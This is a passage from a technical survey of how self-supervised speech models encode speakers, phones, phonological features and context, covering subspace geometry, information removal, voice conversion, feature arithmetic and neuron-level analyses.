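A single frame of speech usually has both a speaker and a phone, so the next problem is how one vector can encode both. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, proposed that models encode them in separate directions, because the two vary independently in speech. Suppose that the vector for a frame of phone $p$ by speaker $s$ is

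$$z = m + a_s + b_p + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_s$ the speaker's contribution, $b_p$ the phone's, and $\varepsilon$ everything else. The average of all of one speaker's frames is then roughly $m + a_s$ plus an average phone contribution, which is about the same for everyone who says a similar mix of phones. Differences between these averages therefore come from the speakers. The average of all frames of one phone, over all speakers, isolates the phone in the same way.

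Liu and colleagues calculated one average for each of 40 speakers and one for each of 39 phones, then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each set separately. PCA finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The directions from the speaker averages span the speaker subspace, and those from the phone averages span the phone subspace. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, one from each subspace, $|u \cdot v|$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel.

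Liu and colleagues studied two versions of CPC and one of APC, which are recurrent networks that learn by predicting future frames. For each of the 20 main speaker directions in the larger CPC model, they found the closest phone direction. The cosine between the two averaged 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees, and the largest was 0.26.

Angles near 90 degrees are normal in high-dimensional spaces. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.11 with the closest of 39 unrelated directions. The result therefore shows that the speaker and phone directions are about as unrelated as random ones, but it doesn't show that training pushed them apart. Comparisons with other representations are more informative. Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues found that the first two speaker directions and the first two phone directions were strongly aligned in an untrained CPC network.

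The separation isn't complete in the trained CPC model either. Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for each combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 main directions of these averages, ten matched only phone directions and one matched only a speaker direction. The other two matched both, and separated men from women and some phones from others.

### Projecting out the speaker

To remove a speaker direction $v$ of length 1, Liu and colleagues subtract the part of each vector that lies along it:

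$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

The effect on phones depends on the angle between the speaker direction and the line joining the phones' averages. For example, in a two-dimensional space, the speaker direction might be $(1, 0)$ and the averages of two phones might be 1 unit apart.

| Angle between phone difference and speaker direction | Phone difference before | Phone difference after | Length left |
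|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

In general, the remaining length is the sine of the angle. All differences between speakers along $(1, 0)$ disappear in both cases, but at 30 degrees the phone difference also loses half its length. A probe may still tell the phones apart if the frames of each phone lie close together in the remaining direction.

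Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions and trained new linear probes on what was left. They also ran an ABX test in which *X* came from a different speaker than *A* and *B*. The table gives error rates in per cent before and after removal.

| Model | Speaker | Phone | ABX across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, large | 0.5 → 82.3 | 25.2 → 25.4 | 4.1 → 3.8 |
| CPC, small | 10.2 → 84.7 | 36.5 → 37.2 | 8.1 → 6.7 |
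| APC | 15.5 → 85.5 | 36.3 → 36.8 | 9.8 → 9.2 |

Phones remained almost as easy to decode, and the ABX errors fell because differences between voices no longer added to the distances. But in the large CPC model, the probe still identified the speaker 17.7% of the time, about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers.

Speaker information is harder to remove for speakers who weren't used to learn the speaker directions. In the large CPC model, projecting out 57 directions learned from 251 other people left the speaker probe with an accuracy of 34.5%. Subtracting each utterance's average vector is simpler and removed slightly more speaker information, leaving an accuracy of 31.0%. However, projection gave lower ABX errors in that model, and it can process each frame as it arrives.

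### Cumulative residual variance

Pairs of angles don't give a single measure of separation, and they count minor directions as much as major ones. Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues therefore introduced cumulative residual variance (CRV). To calculate it for phones with respect to speakers, they remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the largest. After each removal, they measure the share of the variance among the phone averages that remains. They plot this share against the share of speaker variance removed so far, and CRV is the area under the curve:

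$$\mathrm{CRV}(\text{phone} \setminus \text{speaker}) = \sum_k \lambda_k r_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the share of speaker variance along the $k$th speaker direction, and $r_k$ is the share of phone variance left after removing the first $k$ speaker directions. If the subspaces are orthogonal, every $r_k$ is 1 and so is CRV. In the two-dimensional example, with a single speaker direction, CRV is 1 at 90 degrees and 0.25 at 30 degrees, because variance scales with the square of length. Swapping phones and speakers generally changes the value.

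All six trained models, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, had high CRV for phones with respect to speakers. The untrained HuBERT also reached fairly high values in its last layers, so training doesn't account for all of the separation. Across the layers of each trained transformer, CRV and phone accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.78.

Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues also studied isotropy, which is how evenly variance is spread over the directions. CRV measures isotropy when the phone directions are removed from the phone averages themselves. With $n$ equally important directions, CRV is $(n-1)/2n$, which is 0.25 for two directions and approaches 0.5 for many. If one of two directions has 90% of the variance, CRV is only 0.09.

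The isotropy of the phone averages correlated more closely with phone accuracy than orthogonality did, with a correlation of 0.94 over all models and layers. Phones may therefore be easy to decode mainly because their averages spread out in many directions, and less because those directions avoid the ones that encode the speaker. These correlations don't establish the cause, since neighbouring layers are similar and training could improve isotropy, orthogonality and phone accuracy together. Within the trained models, neither isotropy nor orthogonality correlated consistently with speaker accuracy. The isotropy of individual frames didn't consistently predict accuracy either.

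### Tone and other languages

Gubian and colleagues applied the same method to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, and tested them on five languages with 40 speakers each. Phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal for every combination of model and test language, apart from irregularities around layer 11. Training on the test language improved the identification of phones and tones, but not of speakers.

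Tone was somewhat less separate from speaker identity than phones were, and trained models differed less from an untrained one for tone than for phones. The weaker separation is plausible because tone is a pattern of pitch and speakers differ in average pitch. Tone and speaker identity were most separate when a model was trained and tested on the same tonal language.

If models separate properties because those properties vary independently, properties that depend more on each other should share more directions. Tones and phones fit this prediction. Their subspaces were most orthogonal in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai, and the statistical dependence between tones and phones increased in the same order. With only three languages, however, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

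### Changing the voice

Another way to study the geometry is to alter the vectors and turn them back into sound. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) applied PCA to utterance averages from layer 6 of WavLM Large. The main direction correlated with pitch and gender. Adding multiples of it to every frame, then converting the frames to speech with a neural vocoder, moved average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz but changed loudness by only about 5 decibels. The second direction moved loudness between 40 and 70 decibels. Directions that correlated with the first formant or with small irregularities in the voice had no systematic effect on those properties, so correlation alone was not enough to predict whether a direction could control a property.

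Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *LinearVC*, used the same layer to convert speech from one speaker's voice to another's. They match each frame from the source speaker with the most similar frame from the target speaker. With the source frames as the rows of $X$ and their matches as the rows of $Y$, they find the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2$$

The frames of a new source utterance are multiplied by $W$, and the result is passed to a vocoder. The matching needs no transcripts, and it works only because frames of similar sounds spoken by different people lie close together.

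A single linear map can change the speaker's voice while keeping the words. On LibriSpeech, a recogniser got 4.9% of the words wrong in the converted speech, compared with 4.3% in the original recordings. Listeners rated the converted speech's similarity to the target speaker at 67.5 out of 100, about the same as for a method that replaces each frame with real frames from the target speaker.

Kamper and colleagues then restricted the map. The equal error rate below measures how often a speaker verifier confuses converted speech with real speech by the target speaker. At 50%, the verifier can't distinguish the two.

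| Permitted map | Word error rate (%) | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by a fixed vector | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Rotation or reflection | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Any matrix | 5.4 | 31.8 |

Kamper and colleagues take this as support for separate content and speaker subspaces. The results also show that the sum $m + a_s + b_p$ is too simple. If speakers differed only in $a_s$, a shift would be enough to convert one voice into another. In practice, the shift changed the voice but did not closely match the target. Rotation did much better, which suggests that the arrangement of phones also differs from speaker to speaker.

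Acoustics gives a reason to expect this. A vocal tract that is one-sixth shorter raises all formants by about 20%. In a man's *ee*, the second formant rises 460 Hz from 2,300 Hz, but in the vowel of "father" it rises only 220 Hz from 1,100 Hz, so a change of speaker affects each vowel differently. Part of rotation's advantage could instead come from its flexibility, since a rotation in 1,024 dimensions has about 524,000 free parameters and a shift has 1,024. But allowing any matrix, which has twice as many free parameters as a rotation, added only four points.

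In a further version, Kamper and colleagues wrote each speaker's frames as $X_k \approx C S_k$, where $C$ is content that all speakers share and $S_k$ is a map specific to speaker $k$. With only 16 dimensions for content, the recogniser got fewer than 4% of characters wrong, but the voice conversion was poor. About 100 dimensions worked about as well as the full matrix. Above 200, similarity to the target speaker fell again, probably because the content began to include the source speaker's voice.

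*SSL-GMMVC* (2026) argues that a single map for each pair of speakers can't adapt to structure that varies between groups of phones, and instead uses several maps for different regions of the space.

### Whether projection removes the information

Several methods lower the accuracy of speaker probes. *Eta-WavLM* (2025), for example, reports a significant drop after removing speaker identity from WavLM with a single linear equation. But speaker information can remain even when accuracy drops. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) measures what remains in layer 11 of HuBERT by estimating a speaker subspace from 40 people, removing it, and training a linear probe to identify 40 other people.

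Removing the subspace of speaker averages, as Liu and colleagues had done, lowered the probe's accuracy from 79.9% to 54.3%. LEACE, a method designed to erase information, did no better, at 54.4%. It first rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated, then removes the directions in which the class averages differ. This guarantees that no linear probe can detect the information in the data used to learn those directions, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new voices. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the speakers used for the probe, accuracy fell to the chance level of 2.7%.

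A probe given only the 40 directions from the speaker averages identified phones 61.3% of the time, slightly more often than a probe given 40 random directions. Removing those 40 speaker directions raised the phone error only from 12.2% to 12.5%, because the rest of the vector also encodes the phones. Such a small increase in error doesn't show that the removed directions contained no phone information.

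More speakers and more directions help, up to a point. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the estimate with LEACE on 1,172 speakers.

| Directions removed, out of 768 | Speaker accuracy (%) | Phone error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

Removing 300 directions from HuBERT's representations raises the phone error only slightly, but speaker accuracy approaches chance only when enough directions have been removed to triple the phone error. HuBERT's speaker information is therefore spread over far more directions than a subspace built from 40 averages can cover.

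Speaker information can remain in the vectors even when a linear probe identifies speakers no better than chance. Suppose speaker A's vectors for two phones are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and speaker B's are the same two rotated by 30 degrees, $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If both phones are equally common, each speaker's average is $(0, 0)$, so there is no speaker direction to remove. A linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than assign each speaker a probability of 50% for every frame. A nonlinear probe could identify the speaker every time by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives 0 for speaker A and about 0.43 for speaker B.

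The success of rotations in LinearVC suggests that WavLM's vectors contain differences of this kind. Liu et al. and Naowarat et al. used only linear probes, so neither study shows how much speaker information a nonlinear probe could recover after the removal. The later layers of a speech model are also nonlinear and could use that information. Both studies also tested single frames, and a classifier that combines all the frames of an utterance could identify the speaker confidently from a weak trace in each frame.

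Clustering the vectors doesn't reliably remove speaker information either, although researchers often use cluster numbers as units of content. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each HuBERT cluster occurred in an utterance and identified speakers from the counts alone. For layer 9, accuracy was 37.7% with 50 clusters and 75.2% with 500. Some of this accuracy may come from a speaker's pronunciation or choice of words rather than the sound of the voice, but finer clusters preserve more speaker information.

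## Phonological features as directions in the representation

A speech model could represent *t*, *d*, *p* and *b* as four unrelated clusters, and a probe could still learn to identify each one. Or it could represent voicing as a single direction, so that *d* differs from *t* in the same way that *b* differs from *p*. The model would then represent a phone from an unfamiliar language as a new combination of familiar features.

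Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to phonological features in their paper *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]*. The square brackets in the title are the standard phonetic notation for phones.

### Arithmetic with phones

If $r_x$ is the vector for phone $x$, the prediction is

$$r_b \approx r_p + (r_d - r_t)$$

Suppose the vectors have only three entries.

| Phone | Invented vector |
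|---|---|
| *t* | (0, 0, 2) |
| *d* | (2, 0, 2) |
| *p* | (0, 2, 2) |
| *b* | (1, 2, 2) |

Subtracting the vector for *t* from the vector for *d* gives (2, 0, 0). Adding this difference to *p* gives (2, 2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the vector for *b*. The same sum equals $r_d + (r_p - r_t)$, which is the vector for *d* plus the change from a tongue-tip closure to a lip closure.

Choi and colleagues found real phones for this test using PanPhon, a library that marks 21 phonological features as present, absent or not applicable for each phone. Four phones form a quadruplet if the first differs from the second in exactly the way the third differs from the fourth. TIMIT's test recordings supplied 236 quadruplets, and VoxAngeles, a collection of words from 95 languages other than English, supplied 468. Together they cover 19 features. Any of the four phones can be the target, so each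 set of phones gives four quadruplets, and the 236 from TIMIT come from only 59 sets.

For each quadruplet, Choi and colleagues repeatedly drew a random recording of each phone and averaged the cosine between the target and the sum of the other three. They did the same for two recordings of the target phone, and for the target and a randomly chosen different phone. The analogy succeeds if the averages fall in this order, with no overlap between their 99% confidence intervals:

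$$\overline{\cos}_{\text{different phone}} < \overline{\cos}_{\text{sum}} < \overline{\cos}_{\text{same phone}}$$

In the invented example, the cosines between *b* and the other three phones average 0.77. If a second recording of *b* has the vector (1, 2, 1.5), its cosine with the first is 0.99. The sum scores 0.96, so the analogy succeeds.

The table gives the percentage of real quadruplets that succeeded, at the best layer of each model's Large version.

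| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94 | 45 |
| WavLM | 92 | 93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61 | 39 |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 19 | 19 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0 | 0 |

All three models trained only on English, and 68% of the VoxAngeles quadruplets include at least one phone that TIMIT lacks, so WavLM's result is good evidence that its directions extend to unfamiliar phones. But the test covers only 57 of the collection's 567 phones, those that occur at least 50 times. HuBERT's drop is harder to interpret, because VoxAngeles differs from TIMIT in its recordings as well as its phones. WavLM trained on noisier and more varied speech, which may have helped.

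### What counts as a success

Because the criterion is an ordering, a sum can meet it without being a close match. In the invented example, the vector for *p* alone has a cosine of 0.94 with *b*, which also lies between 0.77 and 0.99, so using *p* as the estimate, without any arithmetic, would have counted as a success. Choi and colleagues don't report how often a single member of a real quadruplet would pass, though this would be a more demanding baseline than a random phone.

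Differences between recordings also lower the sum's cosine with the target. Recordings of the same phone vary with the speaker and the neighbouring sounds, and the sum combines this variation from three recordings. Given this, a success rate above 90% is impressive, but it doesn't measure how accurate the arithmetic is.

A second test avoids the problem by measuring whether the step from *t* to *d* is more similar to the step from *p* to *b* than to steps between mismatched phones. Self-supervised models still did better than spectral features, although this test could use only 36 quadruplets from TIMIT and 112 from VoxAngeles. HuBERT and WavLM were best at the last layer on the first test, but scores on the second varied less between layers and usually peaked in the middle.

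The first test also depends on how spread out a layer's vectors are. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, all the cosines approach 1 and the two baselines nearly coincide, so low success there doesn't mean that the feature directions have disappeared.

In WavLM, success on vowels had a local peak somewhere in the first ten layers, and success on consonants in VoxAngeles had one between layers 10 and 20, though both were highest at the last layer. Choi and colleagues speculate that consonants need more context because their cues extend into neighbouring sounds. The second test had too few quadruplets to check this.

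The spectral baseline in the table is also too low. Choi and colleagues normally processed the whole utterance and then selected the frames of each phone. When they cut the phone out of the waveform first, success for cepstral coefficients rose from 19% to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles. Both figures are higher than wav2vec 2.0's, and the VoxAngeles figure is also higher than HuBERT's. They suspect the difference comes from how each method normalises the strength of the spectrum. Some of the regularity must already be in the sound, since vibrating vocal folds add low-frequency energy to both *b* and *d*.

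For their next experiment, Choi and colleagues calculated each feature's vector from many phones at once. For voicing in consonants, it is

$$v_{\text{voice}} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiced}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiceless})$$

About 256 recordings each of phones with and without the feature gave nearly the same vector as the full data. A vector computed from a single pair of phones, one with the feature and one without, was much less accurate. Across all such pairs, the cosine with the full-data vector was only about 0.5, even with hundreds of recordings of each phone. Choi and colleagues think this is because the two phones often differ in other features too.

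### Sound from edited vectors

If voicing is a direction, moving a phone's vectors along it should change how voiced the phone sounds. Choi and colleagues changed every frame $t$ of a chosen phone to

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda v$$

and left the other frames alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit is as large as the average difference between phones with and without the feature. They trained a vocoder to turn vectors from WavLM's last layer back into a waveform, then measured the edited phone in the new recording. For each feature, they made 3,000 edits with $\lambda$ drawn at random between −5 and 5.

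Choi and colleagues chose one acoustic measurement for each of eight features. In the table below, the centre of gravity is the sound's average frequency, weighted by the strength of each frequency. The last column gives the rank correlation between the measurement and $\lambda$ on TIMIT, which is 1 if the measurement always rises as $\lambda$ increases and −1 if it always falls.

| Feature | Measurement | Correlation |
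|---|---|---|
| High (tongue raised) | First formant | −0.80 |
| Low (tongue lowered) | First formant | 0.91 |
| Back (tongue drawn back) | Second formant | −0.76 |
| Round (lips rounded) | Second formant | −0.83 |
| Nasal | Width of the first formant | −0.44 |
| Sonorant (air flows freely, as in *n* or *l*) | Ratio of harmonics to noise | 0.65 |
| Strident (noisy, as in *s*) | Centre of gravity | 0.82 |
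| Voice | Centre of gravity | −0.72 |

Choi and colleagues say that all eight correlations have the expected sign, but the nasal result is less clear. They explain that the nasal cavities damp the sound and widen the first formant. This should produce a positive correlation, yet they list a negative one as expected. A negative correlation may still make sense for consonants if nasals have sharper formants than the oral consonants they are compared with.

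Some edits produced sounds that English lacks, such as a rounded version of *ee*. The rounding vector lowered the vowel's formants, as lip rounding does. Other edits changed how a sound unfolds over time. The nasal vector weakened the burst of a *b* and added a low murmur, while the strident vector removed the burst and added noise above 4,000 Hz. The online *Phonological Vector-based Speech Editing Demo* lets users apply such edits to their own recordings.

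The correlations mostly describe extreme edits, because only a fifth of the values of $\lambda$ lie between −1 and 1. They also don't show that each edit changes only one feature. The vectors for nasal, sonorant and voice point in similar directions, since nasals are sonorants and nearly all sonorants are voiced. Making a consonant more voiced therefore also makes it somewhat more like a nasal.

The same procedure with cepstral coefficients produced little or no correlation, even with the slicing method that had raised their success rate to 67%. Passing the analogy test therefore does not guarantee control over the sound.

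The resynthesis depends on the vocoder as well as on WavLM. When Choi and colleagues resynthesised unedited vectors, the acoustic measurements hardly changed, so the vocoder is fairly accurate. A second version of the vocoder, trained on 102 languages, gave similar trends on VoxAngeles. But both versions have the same design, and large values of $\lambda$ produce vectors unlike any in their training data.

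The experiment shows that the last layer's vectors convey voicing to the vocoder, a separate network trained to decode them. It can't show that WavLM itself uses the voicing direction to predict hidden speech, because the edit comes after the last layer. Testing that would require editing an earlier layer and measuring WavLM's own predictions.

### Neighbouring phones in one frame

The arithmetic also works on single frames. In their follow-up, Choi and colleagues replaced the average over each phone with its central frame, and about as many analogies succeeded, often more. They then tested whether that frame also encodes the phones on either side. For example, they calculated a voicing vector for the previous phone:

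$$v^{(-1)}_{\text{voice}} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiced}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiceless})$$

Here $r$ is still the central frame of the current phone. The hypothesis is that each frame is roughly a sum over positions $k$ and features $i$,

$$r \approx m + \sum_k \sum_i f_i(p_k)\, v_i^{(k)}$$

where $m$ is an average vector and $f_i(p_k)$ is 1 if the phone $k$ places away has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. In the middle of the vowel of "seen", the vector would include a high front vowel at position 0, a voiceless strident at −1 and a nasal at +1.

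In the later layers, some analogies succeeded for the previous and next phones, but almost none did for phones two places away. With mel spectrograms and cepstral coefficients, analogies succeeded only near the centre of the phone itself. Their analysis windows were 128 milliseconds long (2,048 samples at 16,000 samples a second), which is longer than most phones, so a long window alone was not enough for analogies to succeed further from the centre.

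A model that encodes several phones in one vector must also encode their order. If it used the same voicing direction for every position, a voiced phone after a voiceless one would give the same sum as a voiceless phone after a voiced one. If the current phone's voicing instead lies along (1, 0) and the previous phone's along (0, 1), the first case gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1).

Choi and colleagues found that in WavLM's last layer, vectors for different phone positions were nearly orthogonal, even for the same feature. The relationships between features were similar at every position, with high opposed to low and voicing close to sonorance. The vectors became shorter with distance from the current phone, but directions for phones two places away were still detectable. The analogy test may therefore miss weaker information about the context.

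As with speaker and phone directions, near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal. Comparing the same feature at two positions is more informative, because a reused voicing direction would give a cosine of 1. Choi and colleagues also report that, in all three models, absolute cosines are higher within a position than across positions at every layer. Part of that gap follows from how the features are defined, since no vowel is both high and low.

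Training encourages the models to encode neighbouring sounds, because predicting a hidden stretch of speech requires information about the sounds around it. Choi and colleagues hid ten frames at a time and compared the models' vectors for those frames with the vectors from the complete recording. In HuBERT and WavLM, the two became steadily more similar from layer to layer. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaked in the middle layers and then fell. This pattern matches the models' success with analogies, but it doesn't establish that predicting hidden speech produces the separate subspaces.

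### The switch at phone boundaries

A frame can encode the previous and next phones separately only if its vector reflects the boundaries between phones. When a voiceless phone comes before a voiced one, frames before the boundary should point along the direction for "next phone voiced", and frames after it along the direction for "current phone voiced". Averaged over many such boundaries in TIMIT, the frames' similarities to these two directions crossed at the frame where human annotators had placed the boundary. Over a whole sentence, the similarities often rose and fell in steps, although some steps were weak or irregular. A fixed window of context would not produce steps that line up with phones of different lengths.

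The average can hide errors at individual boundaries, which Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*. They projected each frame of WavLM's last layer onto the feature vectors to get a score for each feature. Their method places boundaries where these scores change most, then labels each segment with the PanPhon phone whose features fit best. It uses averages and least-squares fits but no gradient training.

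To use the information about neighbouring phones, they predicted the previous phone's features from each frame. Just after a boundary, this prediction should match the frames before the boundary better than it matches the current frame. The table shows how each cue changed boundary accuracy. The R-value is 100 for perfect segmentation and penalises both missed and extra boundaries.

| Cues | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
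|---|---|---|
| Change between adjacent frames | 79.2 | 66.1 |
| Plus change over wider gaps | 77.6 | 72.7 |
| Plus predicted previous phone | 78.7 | 73.3 |
| Plus change in the mel spectrogram | 80.0 | 75.1 |

The previous-phone information helped by only 1.1 and 0.6 points. Changes in the current phone's features already reveal most of the boundaries that the method finds. The comparison still supports the claim that the information a frame carries about the previous phone depends on boundaries.

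Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the method on unfamiliar phones. When it was given the correct phone boundaries, its error rate on VoxAngeles was 6.4% for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4% for phones that don't. The measure gives partial credit for phones with similar features, so the 9.4% figure doesn't mean that the method identified over 90% of the new phones exactly. When the method had to find the boundaries itself, the overall error rate rose from 8.4% to 24.3%.

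Reducing the labelled data to 18 TIMIT utterances, less than a minute of speech, hardly affected the results. A fully fine-tuned WavLM segmented TIMIT better (R-value 89.6) but VoxAngeles worse (63.0). Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the layers of four models. WavLM's last layer gave the best segmentation on both datasets, although the step-based analogy test had favoured the middle layers.

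### How far the context reaches

Attention can draw information from anywhere in a recording. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) measured how much of the recording affects a frame's vector. They first gave HuBERT Base only part of each recording, centred on the frame. Once the model received about two seconds on either side, or nearly 30 phones in each direction at 70 milliseconds per phone, the vector was close to its value with the whole recording.

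They also calculated how strongly a tiny change at input frame $\tau$ affects the vector at frame $t$:

$$s(t,\tau) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\rVert_F$$

The frame at the same moment had by far the most influence, and influence fell sharply with distance. The share of influence from other frames rose through the first seven layers of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM and then levelled off, staying below the share in a smaller transformer trained directly to classify phones. Among networks trained for a single task, F0 tracking used the least context and word classification the most.

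The two-second reach is compatible with analogies working only for immediate neighbours, because distant sound can change a vector by providing information about the voice or the room without adding the features of distant phones. Distant sound has only a small effect on phone recognition. A probe on HuBERT's ninth layer had a phone error rate of 12.5% when the model received all the preceding sound but only 400 milliseconds of what followed, compared with 11.9% when it received the full recording.

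More context can make phones harder to distinguish. *Bigger is not Always Better* (Robertson and Dunbar, 2023) varied how much past sound a contrastive predictive coding (CPC) model could use. Phone discrimination was best with about 40 milliseconds, less than the length of an average phone, and became substantially worse beyond about 320 milliseconds. The best length may differ for HuBERT, because CPC predicts future frames from past sound, while HuBERT uses sound from before and after each frame.

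### Movements of the tongue and lips

Features such as high, back and round are named after positions of the tongue and lips, which researchers can measure with small sensors attached to a speaker's mouth. In 2022, *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech* reported that a linear map from self-supervised vectors could predict these positions with a correlation of up to 0.81, or 0.77 with only five minutes of training data.

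*Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 62 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian. The sensors tracked the jaw, both lips and three points on the tongue. Models trained on English reached an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for acoustic features, and models trained on other languages also exceeded 0.8. A map fitted to one speaker could predict another's movements after a simple linear adjustment, which suggests that the models represent articulation similarly for different speakers.

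Cho and colleagues conclude that the models infer the movements that cause the sound. But a linear map could also predict those movements from phone features. Each phone has a typical tongue position, and a frame that encodes the previous and next phones contains much of the information needed to predict a smooth path between them. Some of the advantage over acoustic features may come from this context, since those features described only a short stretch of sound. The sensors don't record the vocal folds, so the study provides no evidence about voicing.

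*emg2speech* (2025) similarly found a linear map from self-supervised speech vectors to a 31-number description of electrical signals from speakers' muscles. The map doesn't work in reverse, because many different speech vectors correspond to the same muscle activity.

If the feature directions reflect articulation, phones should be less distinct along them when a speaker has trouble controlling the muscles used for speech. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) tested this in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* by studying dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by neurological damage. They calculated the feature directions for each language from healthy speakers, using the last layer of HuBERT Base. For 890 speakers in five languages, they then measured $d'$ along these directions, which is the distance between two groups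 of phones relative to the spread within each group.

For nasality, $d'$ was 4.2 in one healthy speaker and 1.1 in one with severe dysarthria. Across the datasets, the separation for each of five consonant features fell as severity increased, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.56. However, the program that located the phones makes more mistakes on severely affected speech, which would also reduce the separation. Muller and colleagues could not distinguish this effect from that of changes in articulation.

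## Individual neurons and sparse features in speech models

Choi and colleagues needed to know which phones are voiced before they could find a voicing direction. Studies of individual neurons and sparse features instead start with one neuron or feature, find the recordings that activate it strongly, and look for what those recordings have in common. This can reveal properties that nobody thought to label, but it is easy to read too much into a few examples.

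In this literature, a neuron is one entry of the hidden layer in a transformer's feed-forward network. Ellena Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, ran 10,000 two-second clips through the smallest Whisper model and listened to the clips that activated each neuron most. Reid could label 40 of the first 50 neurons in the third of the encoder's four layers. Of these, 37 responded to speech sounds such as *m*, *l* or *th*, two to white noise and one to a microphone.

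Reid also listened to clips that activated two of the neurons less strongly, and these contained sounds that the strongest clips did not. Sadov (2024), in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, repeated the test and was less sure that one of these neurons responds to a mix of sounds. Its strongest clips contain a *j*, and the weaker ones contain *sh*, *ch* or *dr*, which sound similar, so a lower activation might only mean a poorer match.

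Sadov was more troubled by negative activations. The most negative values of the "m" neuron also occurred on *m*, and the peaks of the "j" neuron had small negative values on either side. Sadov took the second pattern as evidence that the neuron doesn't encode sounds linearly, but Whisper's activation function, GELU, could produce both patterns. GELU returns almost 0 for very negative inputs, dips to −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, and then rises. An input that climbs from −3 to 3 and falls back therefore produces a peak with a small dip on each side, and a negative output marks a sound that nearly activates the neuron.

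### Neurons for phones, pitch and gender

In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted activations instead of listening to clips. They studied MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes mel spectrograms as input and has 3,072 neurons per layer. They called a neuron active in a frame if its absolute value was in the top 1%, or about 31 neurons. For each phone, they kept the neurons that were active in more than 1% of its frames, the rate expected by chance. A "female" neuron passes this test for at least 80% of phones when women say them, but not when men do. They used the same method to find neurons for men, three pitch ranges and broad classes of phones.

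To test whether a model uses these neurons, they set the neurons' output weights to zero in a MelHuBERT tuned to identify speakers. The table shows how much the error rate rose, in percentage points.

| Neurons erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Female | 4.1 | 18.6 |

General damage to the network would have hurt both groups, so this is good evidence that the neurons matter mainly for one of them. But the claim in the paper's introduction that the model "fails to identify female speakers" is too strong for a rise of 18.6 points. The neurons may also respond to pitch rather than gender, since many of them belong to both sets.

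In a sequel, *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that encode the speaker more generally. They replaced the labels with clusters, some based on MelHuBERT's vectors and some on i-vectors, which are compact statistical descriptions of a voice. They then removed about 70% of the feed-forward parameters in one step. When they protected the neurons linked to the clusters, MelHuBERT identified speakers correctly 63.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% after ordinary pruning and 64.0% before any pruning. The phone error rate was 9.1% with either kind of pruning.

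It is less clear that these are speaker neurons. There were only two i-vector clusters, which closely matched men and women. Protecting the neurons from pruning also raised the model's accuracy at recognising what a speaker wanted from 67.7% to 82.6%, a larger gain than for identifying speakers. When Lin, Cheng and colleagues pruned gradually and protected only one of the two sets of neurons, speaker accuracy was lower than after ordinary pruning.

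### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network may have to represent more properties than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three properties as three overlapping directions.

| Property | Invented direction |
|---|---|
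| Hiss | (1, 0) |
| Nasal | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Laughter | (−0.5, −0.87) |

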